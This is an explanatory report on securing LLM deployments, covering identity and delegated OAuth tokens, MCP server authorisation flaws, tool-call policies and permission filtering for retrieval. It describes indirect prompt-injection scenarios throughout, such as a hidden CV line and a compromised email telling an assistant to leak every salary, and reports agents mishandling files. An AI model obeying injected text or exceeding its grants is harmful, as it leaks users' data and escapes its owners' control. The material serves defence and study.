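# Layered security for LLM deployments: access control, context isolation, and limits on memory and context

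## How an LLM deployment works and where controls sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues. By itself it can only produce text, so organisations make it useful by connecting it to their files, databases and email. A bad output can then leak a salary list or send an unwanted message. Layered security means putting several controls around the model so that one mistake does not expose everything. Some controls check who is making a request. Others limit which data and tools the model can reach, separate text from outside sources from text the company trusts, or restrict what the system keeps in memory.

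Most of these controls sit in the harness, the ordinary code that assembles a model's prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its history. For example, a hypothetical company assistant serves Ana, a payroll manager who may read salaries, and Ben, a contractor who may read only project files. The assistant reads email from outside the company, can send email, keeps memories between conversations, and shortens its history when a conversation gets long. Ana has told it in a chat never to email outsiders without her approval. That rule exists only as text unless an engineer also writes it into the harness.

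### From login to storage

Suppose the company's pension provider emails Ana to ask for March's payroll total, and Ana asks the assistant to draft a reply. She has logged in, so the harness can link the request to a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which also makes it the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, a service or an agent. The harness may also receive an access token, a signed credential that expires and specifies what the harness may do for Ana at another service. It then opens a session, a bounded series of interactions that share one history and one set of permissions.

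Next the harness builds the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places ahead of the user's messages. It then adds descriptions of the available tools, any persistent memories (stored text that can load into later sessions), the conversation so far and Ana's new message. It often also searches the company's documents and adds passages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text a model can read at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words and are unrelated to access tokens. When the history grows too long, the harness can compact it by replacing the older parts with a summary.

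The model reads the prompt and produces either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a function, such as one that searches a mailbox, and gives its arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the function if its checks allow it, then appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this loop of reasoning, action and observation, which repeats until the agent completes the task or meets a stopping condition. An agent is a model running in such a loop. For Ana's request the loop might run three times, once to read the provider's email, once to query payroll and once to write the draft. The reply then goes to Ana, the exchange goes into the history, and the harness may save a note to memory for next month.

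Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is memory, which in this notation includes the system prompt. The next action, $a_t$, is a draw from the probabilities that the model assigns. To judge whether that action is secure, though, Siu and colleagues need a longer list:

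$$C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

The additions are the state of the outside systems ($E_t$), the set of currently authenticated sources ($S_{auth,t}$) and a graph of who may access what ($G$). None of these is an input to the model call. A harness can paste "the user is Ana, a payroll manager" into the prompt, but there it is only text, and attackers can write similar text.

### One stream of tokens

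Before each model call, software runs all this material through a chat template, which inserts special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where Ana's message begins and which part came back from a tool. The result is one continuous sequence. Hofer and colleagues point out that only the markers distinguish its parts. The model processes an email from a stranger through the same mechanisms as an instruction from the deployer.

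Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands in SQL, the language for querying databases, into web forms, and the database ran them. Parameterised queries solved this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs may never have an equivalent solution. A model has no separate categories for instructions and data; it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

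Anyone who can get text into the prompt can try to steer the model. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. David C's example of the indirect kind is a job applicant who, without logging in to anything, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Ana's assistant is exposed in the same way whenever it opens outside email, and because it can act, an injection can do much more harm than producing a bad summary. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists stolen data, modified files and unauthorised email among the possible results.

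The markers help less than one might expect, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines models' internal activations to find out why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles (system, user, tool and so on) and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell the roles apart from the activations. Since the text was the same every time, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text, so style outweighed the markers. The probes' measure of confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent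 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

This is why a more strongly worded system prompt is a weak defense against injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats injection as an architectural problem for the same reason. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and written warnings as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard boundary.

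But an instruction inside a document can be legitimate. Ana, for example, may ask the assistant to follow the checklist in an attachment. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect injection by its context: the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An injection can also be present in the prompt without affecting what the model does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. This distinction matters when a vendor quotes a detection rate, because detecting injected text reveals little about whether the model would have obeyed it.

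Attack success rates vary widely by model. Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on simulated agents with email, banking, travel and chat tools, and counted an attack as successful only when code confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action. Their stronger method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Against GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, it succeeded about 5% of the time, or about 30% when the attacker had four attempts. Attackers can make many more attempts than that if the agent's inbox accepts mail from anyone.

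### The confused deputy

The underlying security problem is older than LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing information.

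The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names did not help much, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not pass it to the compiler as the output file.

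A confused deputy is a program whose caller tricks it into using authority the caller lacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps the best-known list of LLM risks onto older software weaknesses and places prompt injection among confused-deputy problems.

Ana's assistant is a deputy for Ana, Ben and, in effect, anyone who can email it. If the company gives it a single account that can read everything, Ben can ask for salaries and the payroll system will receive a valid request from the assistant. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, and ordinary access control can fix it. A harder case is a stranger's email that requests the salary list while Ana is logged in, because the assistant rightly has Ana's permissions at that moment and only the source of the instruction is wrong.

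David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises companies to plan for a risk that will not go away. The same article cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the assistant could not query payroll after opening the provider's email. This would protect the salaries, but Ana would not get her draft unless the harness split the job between separate model calls.

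### Roles, sandboxes and allow-lists

Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to principals, instead of listing permissions for each person. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992. According to the *Role Based Access Control* page from NIST, the US standards agency, it became the predominant model because it reduces the cost of administering security. Ana can read salaries because she holds the payroll manager role. If she changes jobs, an administrator removes that one role instead of searching for every file she could open.

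NIST's *least privilege* entry sets a stricter standard, which is that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for users, to the minimum access their tasks require. The assistant is such a process, and it needs only one total for March to answer the pension provider. Ana's role would let it read every individual salary, so a harness that copies her role grants far too much access for this job.

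A sandbox limits what a program can access while it runs. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a restricted environment, usually without access to the file system or the network. If the assistant writes a program to add up the payroll figures, the harness can run it in a sandbox that contains only those figures.

An outbound-traffic allow-list names the network destinations that the assistant's software may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks the rest. This is safer than a block-list because a forgotten entry on an allow-list breaks a legitimate task and somebody complains, while a forgotten entry on a block-list can let data leave unnoticed. The aim is what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a program read data without being able to release it. Confinement is incomplete for Ana's assistant because the list has to include the company's mail server. A salary table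 can still leave in an ordinary email, so a separate control must check the recipients.

Using several such barriers together is called defence in depth, and Microsoft (2025) describes its defences against indirect injection this way. Hardened system prompts and marking of untrusted text are meant to prevent the attack, detectors are meant to spot it, and data governance, user consent and blocks on known routes for stealing data limit the harm if it succeeds. Combining layers adds more protection when they fail for different reasons.

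### What a check can guarantee

Some of those barriers are deterministic checks, in which ordinary code enforces rules and gives the same result for the same input. Others are model-based checks, in which a language model or classifier makes the security decision and can be wrong or manipulated. In its 2025 white paper on secure agents, Google recommends combining the two, and its cloud division puts the deterministic checks in the first layer, outside the model.

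There is a strong case for enforcing security requirements in code before relying on the model. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied the requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary rules could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly validation of tool calls. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because its designers had put the rule against this in the prompt and not in the code. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. But a better model cannot guarantee that an action will never happen, and a company that handles payroll wants that guarantee for some actions. Task completion held steady or rose when the rules were added, perhaps because an agent gets clear feedback when a call is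 blocked and can try again. These agents had a fixed set of tools and tasks, and writing rules for an open-ended assistant is harder.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that checking outputs also has a mathematical limit. Let $B$ be the set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads each output, along with its prompt, and blocks or passes it. The guard is exact if it blocks everything in $B$ and passes everything else. If the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a string belongs to $B$. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard's verdicts would determine membership in $B$, so no exact guard can exist when $B$ is undecidable. Idealised rules about whether a text is true, or what a program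 will do when it runs, are undecidable. For those rules, a guard that misses nothing must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The same limit applies when the guard is a more capable model, because the model is still a program.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard errs in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues note that exactness is still possible when outputs have a maximum length. The more practical result is that a monitor can exactly enforce a rule that only lists forbidden actions, provided the monitor sees everything the program tries to do and can step in before each action takes effect.

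Ana's rule can be checked almost entirely with deterministic code. The harness can compare each recipient with the company's own domains and look for a record that Ana approved this exact message. A rule like "Never send anything that would embarrass the company" can't be checked this way, and a model-based check is about the best anyone can do. Even a deterministic check guarantees only that the rule is followed as written. If a prompt injection adds a salary to the draft and Ana approves it without reading closely, the check passes and the email is sent.

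For Ana and Ben's assistant, the layers and their jobs are as follows.

| Layer | Input | Decision | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and roles | Login and role assignments | Who is asking, and what they may do | Ben acting with Ana's permissions |
| Data permission check | Principal and requested record | Whether the record may enter the prompt | Ben reading salaries |
| Marking of instructions and data | Text and its source | Which label the text carries | The model treating a stranger's email as Ana's order |
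| Isolation of untrusted text | Outside email | Which model call may read it, and with which tools | An email steering a call that can read payroll |
| Session and cache boundaries | Session identity and stored results | Whether two requests may share anything | Ana's data turning up in Ben's chat |
| Memory limits | Proposed memory and its source | Whether to store it, for whom and for how long | An injected instruction returning next month |
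| Context management | History near the window's limit | What to keep, summarise or drop | Loss of Ana's approval rule |
| Tool-call check | Proposed email and approval record | Send, block or ask Ana | Unapproved email to outsiders |
| Sandbox and outbound allow-list | Code to run or destination to contact | Allow or refuse | Data leaving by another route |

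## Identity, roles and delegated authority

When Ana asks for March's payroll total, her request passes through the harness and the model to the payroll service. She logged in to the harness, not the payroll service, so the request must carry any information about her that the service checks, in a form that neither the model nor a stranger's email can alter.

The service checks which principal is making the request (authentication) and what that principal may do (authorisation). An agent complicates both checks because every call involves two principals: Ana, who wants the figure, and the assistant, which chose the specific query.

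### Whose authority the agent uses

The simplest arrangement is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This is the shared account that makes the assistant a confused deputy for Ben. It is easy to run and works at night when nobody is logged in, but the harness alone has to tell users apart, and the payroll log records only that the request came from the assistant.

The assistant can instead act with Ana's own rights by passing along the credential from her login. The payroll service itself now rejects Ben's requests, which is a big improvement. But the assistant can do everything Ana can, including changing the bank account that receives a salary. Ana's clicks and the assistant's tool calls look the same in the log, and an administrator who wants to stop the assistant has to lock Ana out too.

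A delegated access token avoids most of this. The company registers the assistant as a principal of its own. When Ana logs in, an authorisation server, the service that issues credentials, issues an access token that records both Ana and the assistant. The payroll service can then accept a call $c$ only if

$$c \in P_{Ana} \cap P_{assistant} \cap S$$

Here $P_{Ana}$ is everything Ana may do, $P_{assistant}$ is everything the company lets the assistant do for anyone, and $S$ is what this access token covers. Ana's permission to change bank details doesn't pass to the assistant unless the company has also given the assistant that permission. The log records both principals, and an administrator can disable the assistant without disabling Ana's account.

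If the assistant delegates part of a job to a sub-agent, the harness can likewise check that the sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the assistant's. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) classes this as a deterministic check, since comparing two sets needs no model.

### What the access token contains

Most systems of this kind use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. An OAuth access token is often a JSON Web Token, a short list of fields with a digital signature. For Ana's request, the fields might look like this.

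| Field | Value for Ana's request | What the payroll service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Whether Ana may read payroll totals |
| Acting agent | The company assistant | Whether the assistant may do this for Ana |
| Audience | The payroll service | Whether this access token is meant for this service |
| Scope | Read monthly totals | Whether the call falls within the grant |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Whether the grant is still valid |

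The signature lets the payroll service detect any change to these values. An attacker can put Ana's name in an email but can't forge the authorisation server's signature. The model never needs to see the access token, because the harness attaches it after the model produces a tool call.

Each field prevents a different misuse. Without the audience field, the operator of a calendar service could take an access token the assistant sent there and present it to payroll. Expiry limits the damage from a leak. This matters because OAuth access tokens are usually bearer credentials, which any program holding a copy can use. Many access tokens omit the acting agent, in which case the payroll service can identify only Ana.

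Scope is the field most likely to be too broad. If the payroll service offers only one scope, "read payroll", an access token issued for reading March's total also gives access to every salary. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as all-or-nothing for this reason. A user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar interface, including permission to change existing events.

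### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Under RBAC, Ana's role as payroll manager determines what $P_{Ana}$ contains. That role is the same whether she is answering the pension provider or asking for a lunch recommendation.

Attribute-based access control evaluates each request against facts about the subject, the object and the environment. A rule could allow the assistant to read payroll records only when the user is a payroll manager, the record is a monthly total and the user has an active login. This fits agents better than roles alone, but it is harder to audit, and its decisions are only as reliable as its inputs. If a rule depends on the purpose of a request and the model supplies that purpose, an attacker who can manipulate the model can also influence the access decision.

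Capabilities, which Hardy proposed for the compiler, put the permission in the reference itself. The harness would give the assistant a reference to March's total and nothing else, so the assistant would have no valid way to request the salary table. Whoever hands out the references then has the difficult job of predicting what the task needs. Companies can combine roles that set the outer limit on access, attributes that narrow it and a short-lived capability for the current task.

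### Rules on individual tool calls

An access token with a scope such as "send email" does not limit who receives the email. The harness can set tighter limits by checking the arguments of every call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system built on such rules. In its running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy expands to allow both. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to permit Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so the code blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

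Writing a new policy for every request by hand would be hopeless, so Progent has an LLM write and update them. But that LLM reads tool results, and attackers can write tool results. Shi and colleagues deal with this by comparing each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that $P$ allows. An update takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

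An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical constraints can be satisfied together, makes the comparison. Any update that fails the test needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot expand without approval, even if an attacker fully controls the output of the LLM that writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents under injection attack, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these runs, they approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of tools the task needed. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and attack success fell to zero when a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

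*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on three grounds: it covers only tool calls, it depends on correct policies, and hostile tool results may lead it to relax its rules. The first two are plainly right. As an example of the first, an injection can make the assistant give Ana a false payroll figure without making a forbidden call. The third mostly applies when nobody reviews changes that relax the rules. If someone does, the remaining risk is that the reviewer approves a harmful change.

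In AC4A, Sharma and Grossman attach permissions to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its data as a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and each permission pairs a branch with an action. When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which resources the call needs and allows it only if the user's grants together cover them all. In one demonstration, the user grants read access to June 2026. The agent's request for July fails, and so does its attempt to create an event on 29 June, because the grant only allows reading. The same grants work for agents that use a browser, where AC4A hides forbidden parts of the page from the agent.

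Someone has to write and maintain AC4A's mapping from calls to resources, which Sharma and Grossman consider the most significant practical limitation. A wrong mapping can let a forbidden call through. Grants also last until the user removes them, so permission to edit one meeting can later let the agent delete a different meeting on the same day. The evidence for AC4A is two case studies, neither of which measured how often attacks succeed.

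A sequence of calls can be harmful even when each call looks fine on its own. For example, an agent may be allowed to read payroll data and send email, but emailing payroll data to a stranger is a leak. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks information flows in a graph to catch such sequences. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes, and rules over paths in the graph determine whether the harness allows a flow, blocks it or asks the user. The rules are mandatory, so no agent can waive them.

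This also catches confused deputy problems between agents, where an agent with few permissions asks one with more to act for it. Ji and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate on their security benchmarks, with about the same task success as an unprotected agent. They assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents misbehave only when outside input prompts them to. A company that installs tools from unknown developers can't make the first assumption. A fixed benchmark also doesn't show whether the defense would stop an attacker who has studied the labels.

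### Asking a human

All three systems sometimes stop and ask a person. This works only if the person reads the question.

People asked to approve an agent's actions mostly fail to catch the dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier screens an agent's actions, the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers caught 143, or 13.6%, while the classifier caught 89%, according to the website Hyrax. People blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands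 came from programming work, so the numbers may not carry over to Ana's email. But even if the true human rate were three times as high, approval would miss most attacks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command that revealed little about its effect on the files. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before its user study. Only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

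Progent's perfect score with human review probably depends on an unusually attentive reviewer. The low share of updates that need approval may be the more valuable result, because it leaves the reviewer with fewer questions to answer.

Each permission question can also be improved. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as one folder, instead of granting the whole tool. Earlier grants covered 41.9% of calls, so the system permitted them without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, based on interviews and surveys, that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. People can also write rules in advance, as Ana did for outside email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated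 review, and notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying each review to the exact action and showing what that action would accomplish together with earlier steps. Ana would see an approval request with the recipient's address, the final text and a note that the message contains payroll data. If the draft changes after she approves it, her approval no longer counts. Shah and Kathrotia would store the approval outside the prompt, where the agent can't edit it, along with a count of how often the harness has used it. Without that count, a retry might reuse the same approval.

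### Servers that lose track of the caller

Many harnesses now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP client inside the harness sends tool calls to an MCP server, a separate program that exposes tools and often holds the credentials for the system behind them. When it does, a payroll system, for example, can identify only the MCP server as the caller. If the server doesn't check who is calling it, anyone who can reach it can use its credentials like a shared service account.

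*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls it caller identity confusion when an authorised user logs in once and the server then gives later callers the same access. One server in the paper logs in to Slack when it starts and then reads or posts messages for any caller, so an attacker doesn't have to steal a password.

Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis tool traces each path from the point where a tool call starts running code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If the code doesn't show whether there is a check, the tool starts the server and tries the call. They found 2,846 insecure servers (46.4%), in which authorisation was missing, cached or reused across callers.

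The detailed breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, of which 2,554 were secure, so closer to 53% of them were insecure. There was no check at all in 1,279 servers, and 242 checked once and stored the result. The largest group, 1,639 servers, checked at run time but relied on remembered state or applied checks inconsistently. Some servers fell into more than one group. Popular servers were not more likely to be secure. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 23 were secure.

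These numbers describe code and don't measure the share of companies an attacker could break into. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine and accept calls only from the program that started them, so a missing check does much less harm there. Most of the sampled projects are obscure, with 50 stars or fewer. The tool also missed 7.7% of authorisation in a sample of Python projects and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, which could make a secure server look insecure. Still, in a separate examination of 87 widely used projects, Huang and colleagues found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

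Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two public indexes of internet-connected machines, contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 working MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records.

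OAuth servers had problems of their own, which are easier to follow with the login sequence in mind:

1. The client calls the MCP server without an access token, and the server refuses and points to its authorisation server.
2. The client registers there and gives a callback address.
3. Ana's browser opens, and she logs in and consents.
4. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code to the callback address.
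5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches it to later calls.

If the MCP server must access another service for Ana, such as an online document store, it goes through a second login sequence as that service's client. Both sequences must stay linked to the same user. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 had this second login sequence.

All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. In 114, anyone could register a client with any callback address, so an attacker who persuaded Ana to approve a plausible login page could receive her code. In 81, the authorisation server would drop or weaken PKCE, a one-time secret that ties the code to the program that began the login. And 72 did not show the user where the code was going.

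All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested failed, but the team tested only servers that advertised automatic client registration, the feature with the most common flaw. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict enterprise access controls. The result therefore shows that open registration is usually unsafe as deployed, but the security of well-guarded corporate servers remains unknown.

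### The July 2026 MCP rules

The first MCP specification, in 2024, did not require authentication. Later versions added OAuth and then audience checks. The version of 28 July 2026 tightens these rules and removes protocol-level sessions.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to state which server an access token is for, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. A server must not pass a client's token on to another service, so a payroll server that needs data from a bank has to obtain a separate token for the bank. Clients must also send the token with every request. If servers checked it each time, this would prevent much of the caller confusion that Huang and colleagues found.

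The main additions concern clients that use multiple authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, a dishonest authorisation server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The client must now record which issuer it expects and compare that with the issuer named in the response before sending the code. Authorisation servers don't yet have to name the issuer, but the client must check it when they do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients also must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another.

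The same document deprecates dynamic client registration, the source of the flaw in 114 of Zhou and colleagues' 119 servers. The replacement identifies a client by a web address where the developer publishes the client's details. The old method remains available for compatibility, and the deprecation policy guarantees at least twelve months before removal, so the flaw will persist for some time.

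Least privilege is harder to maintain. A client should start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call, a process called step-up authorisation. Each new request includes all the scopes the client requested before. This spares Ana repeated logins, but by the end of a long task the assistant may hold every permission that any step required.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that companies have used all of these ideas in OAuth systems for years. That seems right, and it counts in the ideas' favour. A separate extension, now stable according to the Model Context Protocol blog, lets a company control MCP access through its existing identity provider. An administrator could give Ana's group the payroll connection, so Ana would have it from her first login and Ben, who isn't in the group, would not.

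The biggest gap is that authorisation is still optional. A server that lets in everyone can comply fully with MCP.

### NIST's unanswered questions

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out how much remains unsettled. This NIST concept paper, published in February, asks companies and researchers for answers in several areas:

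- **Identification:** what information an agent's identity should include, and whether the identity should last for one task or indefinitely.
- **Authentication:** what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.
- **Authorisation:** how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent proves its authority, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's identity to the human who approves its actions.
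- **Auditing:** how to keep tamper-proof logs that connect each action to a human authorisation.
- **Prompt injection:** how to prevent it, and how to limit the harm afterwards.

One authorisation question is whether a user who is allowed to read each of several sources may also see an answer that an agent assembles from them. Access tokens don't help much with this, because each one covers a single service.

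The proposed project would build working examples from existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and an attribute-based standard that supports delegation. It would cover agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). The session still described the demonstration as planned, and companies deploying agents in the meantime have no finished NIST guide to follow. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI" and invites further comments on a rolling basis.

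### Correct permissions, wrong instruction

Suppose the company does all of this correctly, and the pension provider then reports errors in some employees' contributions. To fix them, Ana lets the assistant read individual salaries and email them to the provider. But an attacker has compromised the provider's mailbox and hidden an instruction in the latest message to include every employee's salary. The assistant requests them all. The access token is genuine and unexpired, Ana is entitled to the data, and the recipient is on the approved list.

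A narrower grant would have helped if someone had known in advance which employees were affected. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, but they concede that this set is often unknown beforehand. Here the assistant has to read the provider's email to learn which records it needs, and the attacker wrote that email. Sharma and Grossman note that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action. To stop this request, the harness would need to detect that the instruction to include everyone came from the email and not from Ana, and the access token has no field that records this.

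## Permission checks on the data a model reads

An access token that lets the assistant use the payroll service often doesn't specify which individual records may enter the prompt. Once a record is in the prompt, the model can repeat it to whoever is asking.

Suppose Ben asks the assistant for the company's average salary. The company can enforce his permissions in three places. The database and the search software can withhold salary data before the model reads anything. Code can inspect the database query the model writes and refuse to run it. Or the company can tell the model what Ben may see and rely on it to refuse.

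### Filtering before the model reads

The company keeps salaries in a database, which the assistant queries in SQL. In the safest arrangement, the database runs every query with Ben's permissions. Ben's role has no access to the salary table, so the database returns an error and the assistant has no figure to leak, even if an attacker controls the model's output.

Row-level security is more precise. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, such as "the employee number must match the current user's", and the database adds it to every query on that table. If the company used this rule to let Ben see his own pay, his query for the average would run without an error and return his own pay, because his is the only row left to average. Nothing has leaked, but the assistant may well report the number as the company average. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL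 under Role-Based Access Control* that such silent suppression is hard to debug. The harness can help by telling the model that the database applied a filter.

Row-level rules work only if the database can identify the user. A harness that connects through one powerful account may get no protection from them. In PostgreSQL, for example, a table's owner bypasses its row-level rules by default. Some harnesses share a connection and set the current user with an SQL command before each query. A model that can run any SQL can also run that command, so the user's identity has to come from a source the model can't change.

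Documents need a different method because the assistant searches them by meaning. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then converts Ben's question into a vector too and finds the $k$ passages with the closest vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this calculation doesn't depend on who is asking. The paper also warns that most of a passage's text can be recovered from its vector, so the vector store needs as much protection as the documents.

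The simplest fix is to search everything and then discard what Ben may not read. But the ten passages closest to a question about salaries will probably all come from payroll and HR. The filter removes all ten, and Ben gets nothing, even if the eleventh was a project file with contractors' day rates that he may read. The harness can compensate by fetching more. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how much more with an inflation factor:

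$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D(idx)|}{|D(idx) \cap D(r)|} \right\rceil$$

Here $D(idx)$ is everything in the index and $D(r)$ is everything that role $r$ may read. If Ben may read one passage in 50, then $\lambda = 50$, and a search has to consider about 500 passages to find 10 that he may read. For a salary question, 500 may not be enough, since the passages Ben may read are probably rarer near the top of the list than in the index as a whole.

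Filtering before the search avoids the waste but is harder to build. Fast vector search usually follows links between neighbouring vectors, so ignoring the passages Ben can't read may prevent the search from reaching some that he can. Some systems add links to prevent this.

Another option is to keep a separate index for each role, so that every search covers only permitted passages, but the company then stores a passage five times if five roles share it. Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, groups passages by the exact combination of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. It ran 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than an earlier partitioning system, SIEVE, though these results don't measure security. A single index with filtering is more efficient for users who may read most of the data.

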